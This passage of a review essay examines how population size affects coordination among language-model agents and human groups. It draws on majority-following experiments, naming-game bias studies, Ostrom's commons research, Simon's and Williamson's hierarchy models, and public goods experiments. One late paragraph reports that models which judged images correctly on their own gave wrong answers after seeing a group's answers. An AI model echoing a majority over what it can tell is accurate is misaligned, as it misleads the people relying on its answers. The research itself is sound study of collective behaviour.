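Two studies from 2024 extended the optimistic view to AI, using language models that are now several generations old. In *More Agents Is All You Need*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked one model the same question up to 40 times and took the most common answer. For code, where identical answers are rare, they took the answer most similar to the others. On school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 from 35 to 59 percent, above the 54 percent that the 70-billion-parameter version scored with a single answer. GPT-3.5 improved from 73 to 85 percent on the same problems, but only from 51 to 55 percent on a chess task.

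A vote can help a model that is right only 35 percent of the time because these questions have many possible answers. Wrong answers are spread across many options, so the right answer can win without a majority. In an artificial arithmetic task, Li and colleagues found that the gain from voting first grew with difficulty and then shrank. This fits the explanation, since correct answers are less likely to win the vote once they become rare.

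The agents in this study never interacted, so it supports Condorcet's argument but is not evidence about self-organisation. The gain also required more computation, because token use rises in proportion to the number of agents. The smaller Llama model needed about 15 answers to match one answer from the larger model, which took nearly three times as much computation if computation per token is roughly proportional to model size.

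Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, studied agents that do build on each other's work. They arranged copies of GPT-3.5 in networks without loops. An "actor" at each node revised a draft, and a "critic" on each link told it what to improve. Agents passed on the draft but not the conversation behind it, so in the densest network the text that the last agent had to read grew in proportion to n instead of n². Qian and colleagues increased the number of nodes, V, from 1 to 64 and fitted average quality across four benchmarks with a logistic curve:

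f(V) = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log V − α))) + δ.

Quality starts near δ, climbs most steeply around log V = α at a rate set by β, and levels off at γ + δ. This pattern has been called a "collaborative scaling law".

The claim that the study covers more than a thousand agents depends on counting the critics, one for each link. A network that links every pair of its 64 nodes has 2,016 links and so 2,080 agents, while a chain of 64 nodes has only 127 agents. Each type of network also had its own four constants, so a good fit over sizes from 1 to 64 is a weak test of the formula. Most networks stopped improving at around a hundred agents, and Qian and colleagues suggested about 16 nodes as a reasonable choice.

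Their results do include evidence that interaction can add something beyond repetition. Majority voting with an equal number of model calls gained just 0.9 percent and levelled off at about eight agents. Removing the agents' individual profiles lowered quality by an average of 3.67 percent, a modest sign that differences between agents help. But on one of the four benchmarks, short programming problems, a single agent reasoning step by step scored 0.61, while the networks in the main comparison, with about four nodes each, scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The experimenters also chose the networks, so the agents did not organise themselves.

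Later researchers have not found a universal pattern. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, cite work that reached this conclusion, and their own comparison of 260 configurations with equal computation suggests the same. Compared with a single agent, teams ranged from 80.8 percent better on financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, to 70 percent worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. The team with the gain in finance had a central coordinator. Agents that worked as equals gained 9.2 percent on web browsing.

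Voting has similar problems on tasks with many steps. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports that success on one set of web tasks fell from 22.6 to 15.1 percent as the number of candidate actions at each step rose from 1 to 20, probably because votes split between different wordings of the same action. Voting does help on exam questions, but *EMS* (2026) found that going from 9 to 13 voters raised accuracy by only 1.52 percent while increasing token use by 29.9 percent.

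Optimists have to show that larger populations still do better when total computation is fixed and the agents' tasks depend on one another. The finance result holds total computation fixed, but only for separable work under a coordinator. *AgentsNet* (2025) tested dependent tasks, such as choosing a leader by passing messages between neighbours, and success fell steadily to almost zero as networks grew from 20 agents to 100. Some of that fall would occur even if individual agents performed equally well at every network size, because one mistake can spoil the whole solution. If each agent independently gets its part right 98 percent of the time, all of them succeed in 67 percent of networks of 20 but only 13 percent of networks of 100. A larger population therefore has to correct mistakes faster than its additional members introduce them, without using more total computation than the smaller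 one.

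## The case that outcomes change abruptly at certain sizes

Some physicists argue that coordination may change abruptly at a critical population size, much as an iron magnet weakens gradually as it heats up but stops being a magnet at about 770 °C, when its atoms no longer line up with one another. A population might agree up to the critical size and not beyond it, or settle on one convention below that size and another above it. If so, a trial with forty agents may not show even whether coordination gets better or worse with size, as it would if the change were gradual.

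Two research teams have used language-model agents to test whether outcomes change abruptly at certain group sizes. Agreement broke down in large groups when every agent could see what all the others had chosen. But large groups nearly always agreed when agents knew only about their own recent meetings, and their choice became more predictable.

### Following a visible majority

*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2026) tests whether copies of a language model will agree on an arbitrary choice. The preprint, *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025), describes the procedure. Half the agents start with one meaningless letter, such as k, and half with another, such as z. A program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of every other agent's current choice, and asks which letter it wants to support. The agent has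 no memory and does not see its own earlier choice. The prompt contains no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree. In a group of N agents, a round is N such turns, so each agent gets one turn per round on average. The group has fully coordinated only when every agent holds the same letter.

With 50 agents and ten rounds, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. A group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents also failed to agree. The researchers split it into two groups according to the agents' choices and repeated the process on each part until the parts were small enough to agree. One group of 25 agreed quickly.

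To explain these differences, the team measured how an agent's choice depends on the majority it sees. Let m be the number of agents holding the first option minus the number holding the second, divided by N. Then m is 0 for an even split, 0.2 for a split of 60 to 40, and 1 if everyone holds the first option. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

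where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force, which says how strongly an agent follows the majority it sees. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β always joins the majority. The curve fitted nine of the ten models well, the exception being GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same formula appears in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom responds to the average direction of all the others. A higher β corresponds to a lower temperature.

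### From a majority to unanimity

Suppose that 60 percent of the group holds the first option. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses that option with a probability of 55 percent, so the majority tends to shrink. If β is 2.5, the probability is 73 percent and the majority tends to grow. The threshold is β = 1, and no majority lasts below it.

Above that line, the majority grows until as many agents leave it as join it, which happens where m = tanh(βm). The majority settles at about 75 percent of the group when β = 1.1 and at 99.3 percent when β = 2.5. De Marzo and colleagues require unanimity, so the remaining 0.7 percent matter. Even in a unanimous group, each agent taking a turn picks the other option with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or about 1 in 149 when β = 2.5. At that rate, a group of 40 produces a dissenter about once every four rounds, while a group of 4,000 produces about 27 per round.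 Unanimity is easy to reach only if a round produces fewer than about one dissenter, so N must be below e^(2β), or equivalently, β must be above (ln N)/2. If β stays at 2.5, the critical size is e^5, or about 148.

There are therefore three regimes:

- If β is below 1, the group keeps fluctuating around an even split.
- If β is between 1 and (ln N)/2, a lasting majority forms but the group practically never becomes unanimous.
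- If β is above (ln N)/2, the group becomes unanimous, and the time this takes grows only with the logarithm of N.

In the middle regime, the time to full agreement grows exponentially with N, because all the agents have to conform at the same moment. If each agent conforms 99.3 percent of the time, roughly independently, the chance that all of them do is about 0.993^N, which roughly halves with every 96 extra agents.

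| Agents (β = 2.5) | Share in the majority | Average number of dissenters | Chance that all agree at a given moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99.3% | 0.3 | 75% |
| 148 | 99.3% | 1.1 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 7 | 0.07% |
| 4,000 | 99.3% | 29 | 1 in 3 trillion |

The second column does not change, so the level of agreement does not change abruptly at 148 agents. Whether the loss of unanimity matters depends on the task. Twenty-nine drivers on the wrong side of the road would be dangerous, but a software project can still work if 29 agents format their code differently.

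### Estimated limits for particular models

For most of the models in this study, agreement became harder as the group grew because β fell while the β required for unanimity rose, from 1.8 for 40 agents to 4.1 for 4,000. The critical size is where the two are equal. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, gives the published estimates as about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or possibly more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still coordinated at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study.

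These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier and are weak evidence about the limits of current ones. Within the study, the critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so newer models may well have higher limits. The evidence at the largest sizes was limited. In the preprint, the measured time for GPT-4 Turbo to agree came from three runs at 500 agents and one at 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues also compare the limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain, but the experiment included no people.

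### Does majority force fall as groups grow?

A later study by some of the same researchers found no such fall. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used nearly the same procedure with nine mostly newer models and 100 pairs of meaningful opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels and cats against dogs. Because models often favour one side of such a pair, the formula needs a second number, the bias h:

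P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

A bias of 0.1 affects an agent's choice as much as seeing another 5 percent of the group on the favoured side.

The main experiments used 50 agents, but the supplement compares groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 for three models and three opinion pairs. As groups grew, majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the bias tended to shrink. The researchers suggest that a longer list of other agents' opinions weakens the model's own bias and may make the pressure to conform more noticeable.

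This conflicts with the earlier finding that β declines, and the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The later study used different models, meaningful opinions instead of letters, and a prompt that described the others as AI agents instead of friends. It also tested the effect of size on only three models. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) interprets the critical size as a limit on how well a model perceives a weak majority in a long list. If so, newer models might show a steadier β because they read long lists better. However, the 2025 preprint reports no major differences between models or list lengths on simple counting tasks, which is evidence against poor counting as the sole explanation for the decline.

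Even with a steady β, there would still be a limit on unanimity. The β required for unanimity rises by 1.6 between 20 and 500 agents, so a slight increase in the actual β does not keep up. A steady β would prevent the more serious failure, in which β falls below 1 and no majority lasts. Itkin defines the critical size as the size at which β = 1. By this definition, agents with a constant β of 2.5 have no critical size, although they stop reaching unanimity easily at around 148 agents. Critical sizes based on unanimity are therefore not comparable with Itkin's.

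### The naming game

Flint and colleagues removed the list of everyone's choices. In their version of the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form, a program repeatedly pairs two agents at random, and each picks one of two words. Both agents gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees what happened in its last five meetings but doesn't know that the rest of the population exists. Agreement across the whole population earns no extra reward.

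Asking a language model to choose at every meeting would be too expensive in a large population, so the researchers replaced the model with a table. Each past meeting has four possible outcomes, since the agent and its partner each chose one of two words. An agent that remembers up to five meetings can therefore have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would choose each word, and simulated agents looked up their probabilities in the table. This allowed simulations of populations of up to a million, according to a statement from City St George's, University of London, by Quadir.

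The method depends on the table matching the live model's behaviour. Flint and colleagues checked this for one model and one word pair, using memories of three meetings. The table and the live model differed significantly for 4 of 64 memories, when chance alone would produce about three. In three cases they also ran populations of various sizes, made up of live models, and the results closely matched the simulations.

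For very large populations, they replaced the simulation with an equation:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term removes agents from memory k, because each meeting updates an agent's memory. The second term adds the agents whose latest meeting gives them memory k. In this mean-field equation, each agent in effect meets the population average. N does not appear because the equation describes an infinite population, where chance averages out and the same starting point always leads to the same result.

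In many cases, the equation has two stable outcomes, one for each word. In an infinite population, the starting point determines which outcome the population reaches. Every agent starts with an empty memory, so that outcome is always the same. In a small population, a few chance choices can lead to the other outcome instead.

### Bias that interaction strengthens, creates or reverses

Flint and colleagues tested four models on eleven word pairs, which they chose because models are prone to social bias on them. In populations of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

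- It amplified an existing preference. Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" from the start, and their populations chose it more consistently than individual agents did.
- It created a preference where there was none. GPT agents were initially neutral between "White" and "African", but their populations settled on "African" more often.
- It reversed a preference. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" individually, but their populations settled on "gay".

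The direction also depended on the model. Individual agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", yet "her" won among Qwen agents and among Phi agents, and "his" won among GPT agents and among Llama agents.

Larger populations were more predictable for every model and word pair. GPT populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" 60 percent of the time with 3 agents, 72 percent with 10, 98 percent with 100 and practically always with 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in populations of six or more, so a developer who tested five agents would have predicted the wrong word for any larger group. Andrea Baronchelli, the senior author,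 told Quadir that the change has no single threshold size, because it depends on the model and the decision.

Growth prevented agreement in a few cases. Large Llama populations failed to settle on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". For "less" and "more", the mean-field equation shows that neither consensus is stable. Even if nearly all the agents used one word, the other would spread until the population was mixed.

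### Why growth has opposite effects

In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, a larger population gave each agent a longer list to read and, for most of the 2024 models, weakened the tendency to follow the majority. It also added agents who might dissent at any moment. In the naming game, an agent sees its last five meetings whether the population has 24 members or a million, so it chooses by the same rule. If those meetings all ended in agreement, the agent usually repeats the word with near certainty, so dissent is rare once a convention has spread. Growth in the naming game mainly reduces the role of luck. In a population of three, a few early choices decide which word wins, but in a population of a thousand such accidents cancel out, and a slight bias in how the model responds to its memories decides the outcome.

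The teams also measured different things. De Marzo and colleagues examined whether every agent agreed, while Flint and colleagues examined which word won and counted a population as having reached consensus once 98 percent of recent meetings produced a match. When β = 2.5, 99.3 percent of agents hold the same option, so two random agents match 98.6 percent of the time. A population of 4,000 such agents would meet the naming game's threshold for consensus but would almost never be unanimous.

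The Curie–Weiss formula can produce both effects in a single population if its agents have a small bias. When β is above 1 and the group starts evenly split, the favoured option wins with a probability of about

Φ(βh√(N/(β − 1))),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The square root of N appears because random swings in the majority shrink in proportion to 1/√N, while the push from the bias stays the same. With β = 2.5 and a bias of only 0.02, the favoured option wins about 60 percent of the time with 40 agents, 79 percent with 400 and 99.5 percent with 4,000. So growth makes it more certain which side will win, even as it makes a complete victory less likely. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies the same type of model to agents that debate, and likewise predicts that a minimal predisposition sets the group's direction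 once the majority force is strong enough.

### How abrupt the changes are

Many of these changes are more gradual than the term "critical size" suggests. The GPT populations that settled on "African" became gradually more predictable between 3 and 1,000 agents. The size at which an outcome counts as certain also depends on how many times the researchers run the simulation. If a population had a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the other word, 1,000 runs would still miss this 37 percent of the time. The Llama reversal at six agents is stronger evidence of a qualitative change, because the more likely outcome itself changes.

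Other agents show no abrupt change over a similar range of sizes. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) trained populations of neural networks that develop their own names for things, with an average of 100,000 interactions per agent at every size. The rate of successful communication fell by about 1.5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in population, from 99.0 percent with 10 agents to 97.4 percent with 100 and 95.9 percent with 1,000.

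The effect of size can also depend on which agents can meet. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put agents with the same stored probabilities into networks of 1,000 to 100,000. When any two GPT agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95 percent of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. When each agent had only four fixed partners, "he" won 71 percent of runs with 1,000 agents, 95 percent with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. Both populations became more predictable as they grew, but they favoured opposite words. Agreement also took up to twelve times as long in sparse networks, although for one word pair agents reached a consensus in sparse networks but not when all of them could meet.

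Such reversals were rare. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) goes further and argues that network structure explains almost nothing about where a population ends up, compared with the model's own bias and the wording of the prompt. Even if this is right, a universal critical size is unlikely, since developers would have to measure the effect of size again whenever they changed the model or the prompt.

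### What these experiments leave out

De Marzo and colleagues gave their agents nothing to gain or lose. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that adding goals or rewards should make coordination easier. That is plausible if the rewards favour agreement, as they do in the naming game, but it does not follow for a social dilemma, in which a fisher gains by taking more than the quota. This gain might act like a bias towards overfishing. A strong majority force could resist that bias if most fishers already kept to the quota, but would help to preserve overfishing if most did not. Neither team tested agents whose interests conflict.

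The critical sizes that De Marzo's and Flint's teams estimated are also all for choices between two options, and more options could shift them. Agents can still agree when there are more options. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which populations of 24 agents reliably agreed on one of ten names.

Every population also consisted of copies of a single model. This is a reasonable approximation for a developer who runs four thousand copies of one model, but not for a marketplace where agents from several companies meet. Qwen and GPT populations settle on different pronouns, and the single-model results do not show which pronoun would prevail in a mixed population, or whether the agents would agree on one at all.

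The largest gap is between agreement and governance. When agents all choose k over z, they have not made a rule that any of them might want to break, and they have no procedure for enforcing or changing their choice. De Marzo himself calls majority-following a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself. Agents may also agree on something false. Dolan describes another experiment by De Marzo's team in which models that judged simple images perfectly on their own often gave wrong answers after seeing a group give them. *In Search of Machine Normativity* questions whether some of the agreed words are norms, since a large enough population that starts from the same conditions never reaches the alternative.

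Governance also requires a population to be able to abandon a bad rule, and a strong majority force makes this harder. In the conformity study, groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When they started evenly split, they consistently settled on the first. When 90 percent started with the second, virtually every group stayed with it. According to the Curie–Weiss formula, a group can remain stuck in this way if β is above 1 and the size of the bias is below

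√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2.5 the limit is 0.36, so a group could stay with an option even if its members' bias against it were as strong as the effect of moving 18 percent of the group to the other side. More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs tested on Gemma fell within the range where this can happen. A small group may still escape through a run of chance choices, but such runs become rarer as the group grows. A large population that follows majorities may therefore need some other way to reconsider its choices, such as a scheduled vote in which agents cannot see how the others are voting.

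## The case that institutions matter more than numbers

Some political scientists and economists think that institutions, such as scheduled votes, determine how well a population governs itself far more than headcount does. In their view, growth does harm only when the rules don't change with it. Four thousand fishers would soon be in trouble if they ran their fishery like a crew of forty, but they could instead divide into crews, appoint inspectors and send delegates to a council.

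### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, studied communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that had managed shared pastures, forests or irrigation canals for generations. Their detailed rules differed too much to explain why all of them had lasted, so Ostrom looked for broader features that they had in common. Every community had seven:

- clear limits on who may use the resource
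- rules that suit local conditions
- a say for most users in changing those rules
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users
- penalties that start small and grow with serious or repeated offences
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes
- freedom to make rules without interference from outside authorities.

The larger and more complex systems had an eighth feature, "nested enterprises", in which small units run their own affairs inside larger ones. Monitoring, graduated penalties and nesting each deal with a problem that grows with the population.

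In many of the systems that Ostrom studied, people could notice with almost no effort when someone stopped contributing, which Olson expected to go unnoticed in a large group. Where farmers take turns irrigating, the farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep the water running, but the next farmer is waiting beside the canal. Each has to watch only one neighbour, however many farmers share the canal. Some Spanish communities also had guards, who kept part of the fines and could lose their jobs if farmers caught them slacking.

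Larger populations have more rule-breaking, even if their members are just as honest. If each member keeps a rule on 99 percent of days, a group of forty has a violation every two or three days, while a group of four thousand has about forty a day. Members who stopped cooperating as soon as anyone broke the rule would hardly ever cooperate in the larger group. Ostrom argued that members instead follow the rules as long as most others do. Occasional offenders pay a small fine, which reassures everyone else that offenders get caught, and only persistent offenders face heavy fines or banishment. A fine punishes only the offender, whereas withdrawing cooperation hurts other members too.

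Nesting small groups within larger ones keeps most decisions among people who can deal with one another directly. In the northern Philippines, nine irrigation associations called zanjeras jointly maintain a 100-metre dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock, which the river destroys at least once a year. Together they had 431 shareholders in 1980. Each zanjera had between 20 and 73 members and ran its own finances, and teams of five to ten looked after the smaller canals. The heads of the zanjeras formed the board that decided when to rebuild the dam. The zanjeras supplied seven teams for the rebuilding, each with its own section, so every team could see whether another was falling behind. Members turned up for about 94 percent of their required days.

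Ostrom pointed out that group size alone could not explain which communities succeeded. Spanish irrigation systems with up to 13,500 farmers had lasted, while about 200 fishers in Mawelle, Sri Lanka, could not keep newcomers out. The large successes had all built bigger units out of smaller ones that already worked, which takes less effort than organising thousands of strangers from scratch. In California's Mojave Desert, by contrast, organisers tried to assign water rights for fifteen basins and an underground river all at once, and failed.

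### Building from small units

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon gave a more general reason to build large systems from small units. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts and often have to stop to answer the phone. When Tempus stops, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora assembles ten parts into a stable unit, ten of these into a larger unit and ten larger units into a watch, so when he stops he loses only the unit he is working on. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, while Tempus has only one. But if the phone rings once for every hundred parts added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora by Simon's estimate, or about 2,000 times as long by an exact count.

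A mistake, like an interruption, can ruin a whole group's work. But if teams complete and check their own parts before combining them, the group loses only one team's work.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its units are much stronger than interactions between them. He imagined a building whose rooms are fairly well insulated from each other and divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out in hours, almost independently of the other rooms, while the whole building takes days. Once each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track how the building does. A team of agents in a nearly decomposable population can likewise settle its daily work alone, and the other teams need only a summary of it.

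Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, although he thought such systems were common in nature and society. A population can also stop being nearly decomposable as it grows. Suppose agents work in teams of ten, and each agent deals with all nine teammates and with 1 percent of the agents outside the team. In a population of forty, 97 percent of an agent's contacts are teammates. In a population of four thousand, each agent has about forty contacts in other teams, and only 18 percent of its contacts are teammates. Dividing into teams solves the problem of size only if the number of outside contacts per agent stays limited.

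### The arithmetic of hierarchy

A population can limit outside contacts by routing them through coordinators. If ten people report directly to each coordinator, a span of control of ten, then 1,000 workers need 100 team coordinators, ten coordinators above them and one at the top, or 111 in all. These 1,111 people have 1,110 reporting links, compared with 499,500 possible pairs among the workers alone. In the 1,000-hour job described earlier, each worker would have one half-hour meeting and each coordinator at most eleven, or 5.5 hours. Ten thousand workers would need one more level of coordinators, but nobody would have more than eleven meetings.

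With extra levels, messages pass through more hands and lose more along the way. If each of three levels passes on 95 percent of what matters, about 86 percent (0.95³) arrives. The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that such losses limit how large a firm can grow. His evidence included experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In one, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous person's copy, and the final drawing was recognisably a cat. Williamson expected some loss even when everyone in the firm wants the same thing, and more when they do not.

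His model, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate it, uses a for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, and s for the span. With m steps between the top and the workers, the firm has N = s^m workers, and a fraction a^m of the top manager's intentions reaches them. Substituting for m gives a scaling law:

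fraction that arrives = N^(ln a / ln s).

With a span of ten, the exponent is about −0.02 if each level passes on 95 percent and −0.10 if it passes on 80 percent.

| Workers | Coordinators | Arrives at 95% per level | Arrives at 80% per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 100 | 11 | 90% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 111 | 86% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 81% | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 111,111 | 74% | 26% |

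These losses are gradual, but they can still stop a firm from growing, because each new level multiplies the wage bill by s and useful output by only a × s. Suppose each worker costs 75 cents in wages, including a share of the managers' pay, and would produce a dollar of output if nothing were lost. If the firm can only add whole levels, profit is highest at 100,000 workers when each level passes on 95 percent, and at 100 workers when each passes on 90 percent. A small error in measuring a can therefore change the predicted limit by a factor of 1,000.

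Other economists disputed that firm size must have a limit. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) argued that the height of a hierarchy does not restrict a firm's size if employees cannot tell when their supervisors are checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn rejected that result and concluded from a simulation that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, with or without a hierarchy.

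Williamson's argument is strongest for instructions that people retell from memory. If everyone reads a written rule directly, it reaches them in one step however large the population is, and computer programs can copy text without error. Coordinators still lose detail when they condense ten reports into one, but less information has to pass between levels if small units make most decisions themselves, as the zanjeras do.

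### When a leader is worth the cost

*A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups* (Hooper, Kaplan and Boone, 2010) uses a repeated public goods game to examine why self-interested people would accept leaders, who often take more than an equal share. In the baseline example, each contribution costs 1 and produces a benefit of 2, and a group plays ten rounds on average. Some members, called mutual monitors, always contribute, and they also pay 0.05 per round to check each of the other members and 0.15 to punish each defector. Reluctant cooperators contribute only after someone has punished them.

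A single monitor among reluctant cooperators can make a net gain, because everyone contributes from the second round on. But the cost of checking grows with the group, while the monitor's gain from full cooperation stays at 1 per round. With these numbers, a lone monitor profits only in groups of up to 13, and doubling the costs of checking and punishing lowers the limit to 7. Monitors also do worse than members who contribute but leave the checking to others.

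A leader can solve both problems by doing all the checking in return for a share of the benefits. If 40 members all check one another, they spend 78 per round, almost twice the 40 that they gain by cooperating, while one leader can check all 40 for 2. Once everyone contributes and pays the leader's tax, any rate between 2.5 and 50 percent leaves both leader and members better off than they would be without cooperation, whatever the size of the group. Hooper and colleagues therefore expect people to prefer a leader when a task needs more members than can police one another, and to do without one in smaller groups. However, they assume that the leader spends the same amount on checking each member in a group of any size. A leader of four thousand would probably need assistants, which would lead to the losses that Williamson described.

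Leaders may also help a group to agree faster. Perret, Hart and Powers (2020), in *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy*, simulated groups of up to 1,000 members, each starting with an opinion between 0 and 1. In each discussion, one member speaks to 30 others, who move towards the speaker's opinion. Listeners move 1 percent of the way towards an equal, but followers move halfway towards a leader. A leader is also 81 times as likely as a follower to speak next. Without leaders, a group needed about six discussions per member to agree, or nearly 6,000 for a group of 1,000. With a single leader, groups needed fewer discussions, and the number rose more slowly with group size.

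Perret and colleagues then let influence pass from parents to children in a population that started as 50 groups of 50. Groups produced less when they decided slowly, and influential members could sway decisions to get a larger share for themselves. A minority of leaders and a majority of followers evolved, and the groups grew to several hundred members. Growth and hierarchy reinforced each other, because groups with leaders produced more and so grew larger, and larger groups saved more time by having leaders.

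This result depends on the assumption that only one member speaks at a time and only 30 listen, however large the group. If every member heard every speaker, as on a shared message board, a leaderless group of any size would need about 175 discussions. In the simulations, hierarchy disappeared when speakers had many listeners. The model also leaves out the quality of decisions, apart from how they divide the proceeds, so it supports the claim that leaders speed up agreement but not the claim that they improve decisions.

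### What institutions cost and who controls them

Institutions take time and effort to run. Working members of the Philippine federation each owed about 39 unpaid days in 1980, including meetings and celebrations. Hierarchies with a formally designated leader also take more resources to run than informal ones, according to *Being a leader or being the leader* (2019). The resources needed per member need not rise as the population grows, since a hierarchy in which each coordinator oversees ten people has about one coordinator for every nine workers at any size.

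Institutions do become harder to change as populations grow. Ostrom argued that rules are harder to change when more people decide, when their interests differ more and when a larger share of them must agree. A large population can therefore do well under its existing rules but be slow to replace them when conditions change. Letting a few members decide makes change easier, but those few may make rules that harm everyone else.

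A few members may also capture an institution that was meant to serve everyone. In the model by Hooper and colleagues, competition between candidates keeps the leader's income close to that of ordinary members. If members cannot easily replace the leader, the tax can rise towards 50 percent. At that rate, the leader earns 9.5 per round in a group of ten and 950 in a group of a thousand, while ordinary members earn almost nothing. The reward for capturing the leadership therefore grows with the population. Inequality can also destroy the hierarchy. In the simulations by Perret and colleagues, too many members evolved to lead and too few to follow when influence brought very large shares.

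### Making the claim testable

Even if institutions explain why a group succeeds, its size may explain why it has those institutions. Suppose a group does well with forty members, appoints an inspector on reaching four hundred and continues to do well. Its own history shows no harm from growth, but a comparison of small and large groups without inspectors would show a great deal of harm. Size still matters to this group because growth made the inspector necessary. The groups without inspectors are the better guide for a developer who moves from forty agents to four thousand without changing the rules, unless the agents can create the missing institution themselves.

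The view may also be unfalsifiable, because its supporters can attribute a large population's success to good institutions and its failure to poor ones. Ostrom drew the design principles from communities she had selected because they had lasted, so their survival cannot independently test the principles. She called the list "quite speculative" and did not claim that any of the principles was necessary.

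Supporters can avoid this problem by stating in advance which institution is enough at which size. With the leadership model, researchers could measure the resources spent on checking and punishing in groups of five, calculate the size at which mutual monitoring should fail, and then observe whether it does and whether a leader restores cooperation. In Williamson's model, the loss between two levels predicts the loss across five. For nested teams, the relevant measure is the number of outside contacts per agent, at forty agents and again at four hundred. If a population of four thousand had the specified institution in working order and still did much worse than a population of forty, the prediction would have failed, even if supporters then proposed a further institution.

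## Does free riding increase with group size?

How much a large population needs institutions depends partly on how its members behave without them. Experimenters study this behaviour by having groups of different sizes play social dilemmas with no fines, leaders or reputations.

Olson's followers expect contributions to fall as groups grow, because each member's share of the benefit shrinks. Their opponents expect contributions to hold steady or rise, because a larger group has more to gain by cooperating. Basic game theory predicts no effect, since purely self-interested players who know which round is last contribute nothing at any group size.

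The marginal return is k/n, so an experimenter who increases the group size n must either let the return fall or raise the multiplier k. Experiments whose results on group size seem to conflict often differ in this choice.

### Larger groups with the same marginal return

*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of 4 and 10. Free riding was more common in the larger groups when each member's marginal return from the public good fell as the group grew, but not when it stayed the same.

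Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students, most of whom played for up to three extra points on their course grade. In each of ten rounds, a student divided 50 tokens between a private account and a group account. Groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10 when the marginal return was 0.30, but size made no discernible difference when it was 0.75. Free riding was still common in the largest groups. By the tenth round, 35 to 40 percent of the members of two groups of 100 contributed nothing, while 15 to 20 percent contributed everything.

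Attendance may explain some of the gap between small and large groups, but it is not the main reason that large groups did well. Each round lasted several days, and the software recorded anyone who missed it as contributing nothing. In groups of 4 with the lower return, the share of players who missed a round reached 60 percent towards the end, compared with 35 to 45 percent in groups of 100. However, three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single sitting contributed even more than those playing for course credit.

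Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, recruited 1,110 people from the general public because students are an unusual population. Participants played online in groups of 10, 40 or 100, with a marginal return of 0.3. A group ten times as large was 10 percent more efficient. The share of free riders did not change with group size, but those who contributed gave more in larger groups, and their contributions declined more slowly. Participants still kept expecting more free riding in larger groups.

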